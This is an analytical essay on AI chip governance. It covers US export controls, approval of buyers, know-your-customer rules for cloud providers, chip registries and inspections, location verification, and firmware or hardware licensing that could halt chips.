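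The cap keeps China's stock of one product below that of the United States. It does not limit each buyer's holdings, so one Chinese company could in principle receive all 300,000 chips. It also sets no fixed ceiling on China's computing power, because every additional H200 sold in the United States raises the Chinese allowance by half a chip. A government trying to slow AI development would need to limit each buyer or the total, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

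BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in the standard form, but hardly enough to collect supply forecasts, lists of renters and a description of another party's security. The estimate seems far too low for the time the buyer and exporter would actually need.

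Nvidia has halted its H200 shipments to China, so officials have had little chance to show how strictly they would apply the conditions across many sales.

### Approval by status

The UAE's list of approved recipients comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 14 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that BIS must approve each recipient by name, although press reports described the change as making advanced computing hardware licence-free for the country.

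Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes who is on the list. UAE government agencies qualify, including the armed forces, but state-owned companies do not automatically. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42, an Emirati AI group, and its cloud business Core42 are approved for 270 days, until about 10 April 2027. By then they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

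Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal ruling on their own case. BIS considers national security, foreign policy and the company's compliance record, and consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. It has 30 days to review the request and another five to announce its decision. These reviewers are a smaller and more political group than the committee that certified validated end users, where the Defense and Energy departments each had a veto.

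The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, though an unlisted dealer can buy the chips and pass them on. Approved companies are still subject to the separate controls on military and other prohibited uses. BIS can limit an approval to certain goods, as it did for G42 and Core42, which can receive AI chips but not the wider range of controlled technology open to the American companies.

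The legal basis was somewhat weak at first. The July amendment to the regulations removed the licence requirement only for the weaker of two categories of AI chip. For the stronger category, approved companies had to rely on BIS's statement, in the introduction to the rule, that it would not enforce the requirement against them. A buyer planning a data centre worth billions of dollars would probably want a firmer legal assurance.

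WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs no licence to ship to the five countries added in November 2026 if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. The recipient does not have to be on a list. The supplier must send BIS detailed monthly reports on the products, but BIS does not examine the recipient's security or customers before the chips arrive.

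The exemption concerns only the destination. WilmerHale note that an American company in Singapore that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies still needs a licence, because the remote-access control has no exception for American operators.

There is a reasonable case for testing buyers by where they are headquartered, since officials can check this quickly and American courts can fine a parent company or compel it to hand over records. But the location of a headquarters is weak evidence of how well a company guards a building in Johor. Companies can also move their headquarters, and the July rule openly invites G42 and Core42 to become American.

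These exemptions suit a policy of spreading American technology while keeping it from China, but they would be a poor way to slow AI in general. The companies that BIS trusts most include several of the largest developers of advanced AI, and a scheme based on nationality leaves those companies free to grow.

### A certificate for domestic buyers

A certificate for domestic buyers would almost certainly need a new statute, because BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not cover sales within the United States. WilmerHale questions whether the Act fully authorizes even the November rule, since BIS had earlier supported a bill on remote access that Congress has not passed.

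Most American proposals for domestic chip holders would require only registration. The 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, and anyone who acquired a very large cluster to report its location and computing power. The interim threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which is about 130 times the November threshold. BIS proposed regular reporting in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before the agency had finished the rule.

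In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of clusters of the same size to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. Operators would also have had to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have regulated how operators ran their clusters without limiting how many chips they could buy.

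In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model law called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required people who bought or sold high-performance AI chips to report the transactions to a new federal agency, and developers of the most advanced systems to get permits. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, which no country has signed, would leave each government to write its own domestic laws.

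A working certificate would need several things that export control does not supply, starting with lawful grounds for refusing a buyer. BIS can refuse a sale because the buyer's parent is Chinese, but a nationality test would exclude almost no one in a system for American buyers in America. Officials would instead have to judge buyers on their security, hidden owners, past violations and intended use. If the aim is to slow AI, they would also need to cap computing power for trustworthy buyers, because vetting only screens out untrustworthy ones.

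Domestic applicants would also expect stronger legal protection. US law exempts export-control rules like the one on H200s from the usual duty to consult the public, and lets BIS decide many cases on broad grounds of national security. An American university that lost access to its chips would want written reasons, a deadline for the decision and an independent appeal. These safeguards take time and money, but without them an agency could punish a critic by delaying its application indefinitely.

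The certificate should specify a maximum number of chips and an expiry date. A term of two or three years would require a new review within the working life of most chips. The buyer would have to report a merger, a new controlling shareholder or a move to another site, and any of these might require a new decision before the certificate expired. The law would have to specify what happens to the chips when a certificate lapses. The owner could get a few months to sell them to another certified buyer, and a requirement to hold an operating licence could stop it from using them in the meantime.

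Sellers, including those of used chips, would need a way to check certificates. A register could publicly list the companies allowed to buy, but keep confidential how many chips each may have, its sites and its security measures. The agency would subtract each purchase from the company's allowance and add back any chips the company sold or scrapped. Otherwise a company with permission for 5,000 H100s could use the same certificate with four suppliers and buy 20,000.

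### Certifying the buyer or approving each sale

Certification usually takes longer at the start and saves time afterwards. Let C be the staff time needed to certify a buyer and keep up its reports, s the time needed for one sale application, and n the number of purchases during the certificate's life. Certification is cheaper when

n > C ÷ s

If certification takes 2,000 hours and an individual application takes 100, certification saves time only for a buyer that makes more than 20 purchases. A cloud company that orders every week passes that number in under six months. A hospital that buys one cluster every four years never does, so it would be better off applying for each purchase individually. The hours are invented, but any plausible figures would still favor certification for the cloud company and individual applications for the hospital.

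The 30-day review in the UAE suggests that certification need not be slow, at least for companies that American officials already know. But the 30-day limit is a promise in a new rule, and BIS has not yet shown that it can meet it for unfamiliar applicants. Sale-by-sale approval can also leave a buyer unsure whether the chips will come after it has paid for land, power and cooling.

Repeated reviews give officials more chances to catch a bad buyer. If each review independently detects a bad buyer with probability p, the chance that the buyer passes n reviews is (1 − p)^n. With p at 30%, a bad buyer gets through five reviews about 17% of the time, compared with 40% for a single deeper inquiry that catches 60% of bad buyers. But reviews of the same company are rarely independent. Officials who believed a false ownership chart in March will probably believe it again in June, so the real advantage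 of five reviews is smaller than in this calculation.

Having to apply repeatedly also hurts honest buyers. If officials wrongly refuse 5% of sound applications, a company that needs five approvals has about a 23% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. With certification, the company faces the 5% risk only once, but a wrongful refusal then keeps it from buying at all until an appeal or a new application succeeds.

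The worst error under certification is admitting a buyer who should not have qualified. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, one mistaken grant of national status could eventually have released 320,000 H100-equivalents, whereas mistakenly approving a single sale releases only that shipment. Raising each buyer's quantity limit in stages would reduce the damage. Officials could allow a new buyer 2,000 chips, inspect the site after the chips arrive, and raise the limit if the chips and customers match the application.

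Large companies have an advantage under both systems because they have lawyers, compliance staff and existing relations with the agencies, and they spread the fixed cost over more chips. Certification adds to this advantage because a small competitor may have to meet a demanding security standard before it can buy its first cluster. The UAE list shows how easily approval can favour companies the agencies already know. It names eight American companies but not Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Sale-by-sale approval for China also favours large companies, because a small distributor can hardly prove the 50% ratio by itself when only the manufacturer knows how many chips it has shipped to American users.

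Certification looks like the better basis for a domestic system, since large buyers order too often for officials to examine each sale properly. The system would be safer if sellers also notified the agency before every large delivery, as BIS already requires for some chips just below its export limits. Officials would have a short period to object, and the sale would proceed if they did not. Small and occasional buyers could use a simpler licence for one cluster, with security conditions that match its size, so that a university would not need as large a compliance department as a cloud company.

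## Checking who uses the chips after the sale

An approved buyer can rent its chips to a customer whom officials would have refused. The customer opens an account, sends its program and data to a data centre over the internet, and gets the results back without ever possessing the chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a simple case in which an American chip stays lawfully in a foreign data centre while a customer in a restricted country uses it remotely.

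Several companies can stand between the owner and the user. One firm owns the building, another owns the servers, a third rents out computing by the hour, and the customer may be training a model for someone else. The owner of the building may know little more than its tenant's name and electricity bill. Even before the November rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that foreign operators could be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users that came in through tenants and sub-tenants.

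### Why renting fell outside export control

US export law developed around goods, software and technical information. In January 2009 BIS said in an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", in a passage quoted by WilmerHale.

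That reasoning suits a customer who might want the machine itself, to copy it or install it in a weapons laboratory. It doesn't fit AI training well, because a developer mostly wants the computation and keeps the trained model after the rental ends.

In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for AI chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not mention rental. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, and attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Chinese companies apparently could rent the best chips in nearby countries even though they could not buy them. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the older rules arguably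 left remote access open.

### The data-centre control step by step

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Suppose a data centre in Osaka orders 4,000 H100s. The supplier normally needs no licence to ship AI chips to Japan, but it needs one if it knows the data centre will exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

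"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so the supplier can't protect itself by avoiding proof. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and to be able to produce that information. The supplier therefore has to learn about companies it doesn't deal with.

Those checks must cover the customer's owners as well as the customer. A Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese because of its ultimate parent. The data centre must also establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS added this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. It is less clear what happens when the check finds a minority shareholder. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as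 well as ownership, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes customers as covered if Chinese individuals own or control them.

The control also covers customers with no Chinese owner if they train or help train models for a Chinese company, or supply models to one. The last condition could apply widely. Read literally, it might include a Korean developer that sells its model to a Chinese car maker.

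The table applies these tests to different customers who each want to rent 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold.

| Customer and use | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Japanese company with no Chinese owners or clients, in Osaka | No |
| Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese group, in Osaka | Yes |
| Japanese company with a 20% Chinese shareholder, in Osaka | Probably not, unless the shareholder has control |
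| Singaporean laboratory training a model for a Chinese company, in Osaka | Yes |
| Chinese retailer, for product recommendations only, in Osaka | No, if the supplier reports the arrangement |
| Chinese retailer, for recommendations and a chatbot, in Osaka | Yes |
| Chinese company, for any model, in Texas | No |

The regulations don't cover the Texas case because nobody has exported the chips. The National Law Review points out that the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country.

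The presumption against data centres that can't or won't identify their customers' owners could cost an honest operator in Osaka its supply of chips. This could happen if national privacy law forbade disclosure and the supplier couldn't resolve the doubt another way.

Suppose instead that the data centre opens with Japanese customers and takes on a large Chinese one in 2028. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, so the operator must get a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A supplier that ships without a licence has to warn the recipient of this requirement, according to the National Law Review. BIS can also tell individual companies in writing that particular shipments need a licence, which would help if an informant reported a suspicious customer.

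Checking who uses the chips after the sale is the part of the control most relevant to a general licensing system, and it depends heavily on the operator's honesty. Once the chips are in Osaka, the operator is best placed to see that its customers have changed, but it has a commercial reason not to notice. The monthly reports that BIS gets on deliveries to American-owned recipients do not show who rents the chips afterwards.

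### The transition and the exemption

Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have a 90-day transition, which ends on 17 February 2027. An ordinary licence application can take at least that long, so the time is tight. BIS will review the data centres' applications case by case. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained which factors will count, or what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence when the period ends.

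An operator that ignores the deadline faces "future export restrictions". That threat is serious only for a company that still needs more chips. WilmerHale add that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

Applying for a licence now may also be risky for an operator, because it might give officials evidence for a penalty covering the previous three years. In the introduction to the rule, BIS argues that the 2023 wording, "for an entity", always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half the capacity. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable.

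The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers software that ranks, filters or suggests products and content, such as the feed of a shopping site. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the computing must be used exclusively for recommendation, and the exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images, video or software, even if that system also makes recommendations.

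The use of rented chips is probably also hard to police. The same chips can rank products during the day and train a language model at night. A report filed when the rental starts would not reveal the switch, so somebody would have to monitor what the chips were being used for.

### Did BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act covers transfers within a foreign country, which BIS's regulations define as changes in an item's end use or end user. A chip can therefore count as transferred even if it stays in the same rack. BIS has long controlled goods according to their use, for instance when a buyer wants ordinary equipment for a missile programme, and it calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones.

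WilmerHale objects that the rule appears to regulate foreigners' supply of a service that BIS had said was outside its regulations. The firm also reads BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers.

The argument from the bill is suggestive but not decisive, because an agency may want a clearer statute for a power it thinks it already has. The rule's treatment of suppliers looks fairly secure, since their chips cross a border and BIS only asks what the chips are for. BIS's legal case is weaker against an operator that lawfully imported its chips years ago and has only signed a new customer. It is weakest for the claim about 2023, when BIS's published advice on cloud computing still suggested the opposite.

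A court may never settle the matter. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary grounds for judicial review of agencies and from the usual public consultation, which Commerce skipped here. A data centre could still argue that BIS acted entirely outside the statute, but few companies will want to sue the agency that decides whether they get more chips. A legislature writing a domestic licensing law could avoid the dispute by explicitly including rental in the text.

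### Know your customer, from banks to clouds

Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed customer checks for AI computing three years earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They based the idea on the law that requires banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones.

Under the proposed scheme, a cloud company that gets an order for 5,000 chips would first verify who the customer is and who owns it. The company would keep records of the customer and its use of computing power, and report high-risk customers to the government. It would refuse or cut off any customer the government had barred. The checks would apply only above a threshold high enough to spare developers not working on frontier AI, and the government would revise the threshold as the technology changed.

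Egan and Heim argue that regulating access through compute providers gives finer control than restricting purchases. A provider can give a customer access to 500 chips but refuse 5,000, and it can suspend access at any time, whereas a government can seldom recover a chip that has left the country. They proposed the scheme partly to close the same gap in export controls that BIS addressed in 2026. However, suspending access achieves little if the customer has already trained the model and downloaded it.

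The November rule's threshold counts the computing power available to restricted customers, and most accounts of the rule mention no limit on how long customers may use that power. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold and can perform nearly 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it and performs about 2 × 10^23. A scheme meant to detect large training runs would work better if it counted the total computation each customer performs over time.

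The US government came close to requiring American cloud providers to check their customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make providers identify their foreign customers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required providers to run a written identification programme and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.

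The proposal was more precise about ownership than the November rule is. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined a "beneficial owner" as an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. A fixed percentage is easy to apply but easy to avoid. Five investors with 20% each would all fall below it, and the provider would have to find out whether any of them had substantial control.

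Commerce had not finished its 2024 proposed rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. His own 2021 order still provided a legal basis for identifying foreign customers, but no final rule appears to have followed. The November rule covers Chinese customers of data centres in Osaka or Johor, but for now no equivalent federal duty seems to apply to data centres in Texas, whose foreign customers the 2024 proposal would have covered.

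### What a provider can see

Identity checks show who is renting the chips, but not what the customer is doing with them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues conclude that, without reading a customer's code or data, a provider can often use information it largely has already to determine how much computing a job used and what type of job it was.

A cloud provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have done from the bill, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, the 16-bit figure falls to about 2 × 10^24. The provider can therefore tell, without inspecting what the customer ran, that the customer could have exceeded 10^24 FLOP but could not have reached 10^26.

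Different types of jobs produce different patterns of chip use. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between servers and fairly steady power use. Answering users' questions with a finished model (inference) produces less traffic between servers, and the load tends to rise and fall with the time of day. A recommender system may have its own pattern, which would provide some basis for checking the November exemption.

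These signs are less reliable than the bill. A customer can add pointless traffic, or divide a job among several accounts and providers. Newer training methods also make training harder to distinguish from inference, because a model may spend much of its training generating answers that another program scores, which looks much like inference to an outsider. The upper limit on computing is harder to fake, at least within one provider. Neither the signs nor the limit shows whether the model is meant for drug discovery or cyberattacks.

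How much a provider can see also depends on the service it sells. A company that runs the servers and the scheduling software can see each job. A landlord that only supplies space, power and cooling for a tenant's own machines may know only how much electricity they use and roughly how much network traffic they produce. Most of the duties would therefore have to fall on the company that controls the servers.

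### The privacy objection

Customers rent computing power to work on confidential material, including medical research, unreleased products and legal files. They may reasonably fear that a provider required to police them will read their data, or that the government will build up a record of who is researching what. Foreign customers could move to providers in countries with fewer checks, which would hurt American companies and leave the US government knowing less about them than before.

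Heim and colleagues reply that a regulator can learn much of what it needs from billing records and technical measurements, and that it can limit the checks to unusually large users. A hospital renting eight chips would then notice no difference. For cases where officials need more detail, Heim and colleagues suggest technical methods that could confirm a particular fact, such as the size of a training run, without disclosing the model or the data.

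This seems a good answer to the fear that someone will read the content, but a less complete answer to concerns about the records themselves. The size and timing of a training run are valuable trade secrets, and a hostile government could use a list of large customers to put pressure on them. The example of banking is only partly reassuring, since banks also report many innocent clients. A law could reduce the danger by limiting what agencies may use the records for, setting a date for deleting them and making leaks a crime.

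The November rule creates a different privacy problem because it sends customer information up the supply chain. The Osaka data centre has to satisfy its chip supplier about its clients, and the supplier may have commercial interests in the same market. An independent auditor could check the records and give the supplier only a yes or no. It is not clear from the published accounts of the rule whether BIS would accept that.

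### Registries and inspections

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and site, and the owner would have to report every sale or move. Officials could then ask a data centre to produce the chips it is supposed to have. The closest American equivalent is the monthly delivery reports. According to Greenberg Traurig, these include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Their list does not include serial numbers, and without them an inspector who finds 4,000 chips can't be sure they are the ones reported as delivered.

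Inspectors would not have to check every chip. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald proposed to pair a registry with random inspections. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and an inspector asks to see m of them at random, the chance of discovering the loss is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

If 5% of an owner's chips are missing, a sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, whether the owner has 5,000 chips or 50,000. This assumes that the owner can't see the list of sampled chips in advance and borrow replacements from a neighbour. It also assumes that inspectors can get in. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in recent years, and they need the host government's cooperation.

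Inspectors can count chips to find out whether an owner has resold any. Johnson reports that chips bought by Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, may have been resold. But a count won't reveal whether the owner is renting chips to a company that shouldn't have access, because inspectors can't tell who has logged in by looking at a rack. They would have to examine the accounts to find out.

Suppose the Osaka data centre runs its 4,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 2.88 million chip-hours. If the power readings suggest that the chips were busy 90% of the time, they worked for about 2.59 million chip-hours. If the operator billed customers for only 2 million, it has to explain the other 590,000, which is equivalent to about 820 chips running all month. An undisclosed customer using that many chips would exceed the US threshold. These figures are invented, and real power readings would have a margin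 of error, but the comparison doesn't require access to anyone's data.

Malaysia's trade minister announced a planned disclosure rule in November, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule would provide some of the data needed for such a comparison, since figures for chip imports and power use could expose a large mismatch. A site that declares 20,000 H100s but draws only 10 megawatts, instead of the 25 or more they need, has either left many of them idle or no longer has them. The plan as described does not require operators to name the customers who rent the chips, so it would help more against smuggling than against unapproved use.

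### Location checks

A location check lets officials test from a distance whether a chip is still in the right region. Brass and Aarne (2024) describe the main method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

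d ≤ 200,000 × T ÷ 2

where T is the round-trip time in seconds and d is in kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Chips that are where they should be may still seem further away than they are, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the method needs servers fairly close to the chips. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from another machine in Johor. Satellite positioning would be simpler, but it works poorly inside data centres and is easier to fake.

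The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group proposed a companion bill in the House. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location mechanism, and required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to another place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill does not appear to have become law. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers can choose to install, but smugglers are unlikely to do so.

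Even a compulsory location check would do almost nothing to stop barred customers from renting chips. A customer in Shanghai could use a chip in Osaka, and the chip would correctly report that it was in Osaka. The check would also only inform officials, who would still need the operator's cooperation, or a chip that cannot run without a valid key, to stop the work.

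## Licences enforced by the chip itself

A paper operating licence works only if the operator obeys it. If a regulator withdraws permission from a data centre, the chips there keep running until somebody switches them off. Under a proposal called offline licensing, each chip would do a set amount of work for every digital licence it received, then automatically slow down or halt until its owner loaded another.

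Two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation, described the idea in reports in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops it into a system that a manufacturer might install by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. The chip would not need an internet connection, because its owner could email the chip's identity number to the regulator and load the licence that came back.

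### From signature to shutdown

The licence is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one.

Before it starts work, the chip checks the licence's signature and confirms that the licence contains the chip's own identity number and a higher serial number than any licence the chip has already used. It then records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

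Clock cycles show how long a chip has run better than how much useful work it has done. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and he aimed only to turn chips on or off. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list other things a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, memory traffic and energy. Counting arithmetic operations would fit better with laws that set thresholds in FLOP.

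Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

Suppose a company uses 1,000 H100s to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the run takes 29 days, so each chip needs five licences. The regulator signs 1,000 files at the start and another 1,000 at each renewal.

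Suppose the company fails an audit and the regulator refuses the second renewal. The chips stop on day 14, after 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than half the run. The company still has the partly trained model and could finish training it on any chips that don't need a licence.

In the RAND version that Ansari describes, a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 1,000 chips would then do the work of ten at normal performance, and the rest of the run would take more than four years instead of 15 days.

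A refusal takes longer to work if the company has licences in reserve. The longest the chips can keep running is

T = (R + k × A) ÷ f

where R is the number of cycles left on the current licence, k the number of unused licences for each chip, A the allowance in each licence and f the clock speed. With a fresh licence and three spares, the company could run its chips for another 27 days. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. But honest owners need some spares, because in his design a chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it loses power.

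Metering would also limit how long a customer can use its chips, which the November rule apparently doesn't. A regulator could give each cluster a yearly budget of computation, or slow everyone by issuing fewer licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licensing as a worldwide "pause button" that would work even on chips with no internet connection. If every AI chip ran on weekly licences and no one held spare ones, an international body could halt all the chips within a week by ceasing to issue licences.

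### The hardware it needs

Petrie's firmware design depends on security features that many chips already have.

| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and protection against reinstalling old versions | Keeps the owner from removing the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that the owner can't easily alter | Stores the chip's identity and a record of used licences | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
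| Signed reports from the chip about its own state | Show that it runs current firmware and has used its licences | Medium |
| Several independent usage meters | Reveal false readings | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof parts | Reveal physical interference to inspectors, or disable the chip | Medium |

Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has both features rated "high", but it doesn't give the amount of free secure memory. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence permanently uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days on average. With longer licences, the regulator has to wait longer for a refusal to take effect.

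Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Within a year, it could put the system on new chips and, through an update, on chips already sold. A more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years. He thought the firmware was probably simpler to write than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on gaming cards in 2021, because those limits had to recognise a particular kind of work.

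More than two years later, no manufacturer appears to have deployed it. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that on-chip metering and off-switches still needed research and development, and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. He also repeated an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Counting from April 2026, they would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. The delay doesn't disprove Petrie's estimate, which assumed a manufacturer willing to do the work.

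A skilled owner with physical access to the chip could probably defeat a firmware lock. Petrie expects physical tampering to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles may deter a cloud company that would lose its business if inspectors caught it, but a government that doesn't mind being caught would be much harder to deter. Ansari argues that regulators can't expect to make tampering impossible, so they should aim to detect it, much as international nuclear inspectors do.

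Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building licence checks into the circuits of future chips. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control an essential function, such as addition or data routing, and each would need its own regular approval. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Anyone using the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

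This protection would greatly increase the number of approvals needed for each renewal. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the company with 1,000 chips would need 10 million. Computers can sign that many automatically, but all the company's work would depend on the signing system. The paper describes a design and reports no working chip.

### General rules and individual licences

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device that would seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor, through which all the chip's data and instructions would pass. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Besides turning the chip on and off, the second processor could block work that broke a rule. It could also prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a model took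 less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the model or its data.

Every chip would normally enforce the same rules. For example, the rules might stop any training run above 10^25 FLOP unless the model regularly passes a standard safety test. Two rival laboratories would then face the same limit, and neither would need an official's permission. Whoever set the rules could not easily relax them for only one laboratory.

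Operating licences are discretionary, so an authority could refuse to renew one laboratory's licence after a failed audit while its rival kept operating. Petrie and colleagues think this discretion is useful because a chip can't detect everything that matters. A program that searches for weaknesses in software may do the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Officials who know more about the user can treat the two cases differently, though the same discretion would let them punish a company for political reasons.

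Petrie and colleagues suggest several ways to limit that power. A licence could cover only risky actions, such as very large training runs. It could require signatures from several governments. When a licence expired, chips could also fall back on a "baseline" set of rules, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. The baseline might always allow small clusters, or a particular approved model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model during a dispute over its licence.

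The baseline has to be right from the start, because officials couldn't reliably force owners to update it. If an approved model later proved dangerous, officials might be unable to withdraw its approval.

A government could also use general rules to single out a company, for example by choosing a threshold that only that company was about to cross. It could also stop all the chips at once by withholding an update, since the design may require owners to install one every three months or so. Even so, a rule that applies to everyone seems harder to abuse, because using it against one company would risk affecting others that might object.

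David "davidad" Dalrymple, who devised the original concept and helped write the 2025 report, had wanted chips to enforce agreed rules without telling any authority who owned them or where they were, with no way for a later update to remove that privacy. The report concludes that early versions probably can't achieve this. Officials would still need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of owners and sites.

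The report also suggests that owners could voluntarily lock their chips into a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so. Two competing laboratories could each agree to a limit on training if the other did the same. Neither could back out before the period ended, and no regulator would have to choose between them.

### What exists in late 2026

No government appears to require offline licensing, and no major manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that stop working without a regulator's approval. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences that unlock extra functions on a processor. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a licensing system already in use. It shows that chips can check licences in ordinary business, but it offers little evidence that the check would withstand owners with a strong military or commercial reason to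 defeat it.

The H100 also has built-in counters for operations, data traffic and power, which a licensing system could adapt. Ansari suggests using them first for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate. He considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner because engineers designed them for debugging.

US policy has moved towards getting better information about chips, such as through the customer checks in the November rule. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed the package. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia said at about the same time that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its location software.

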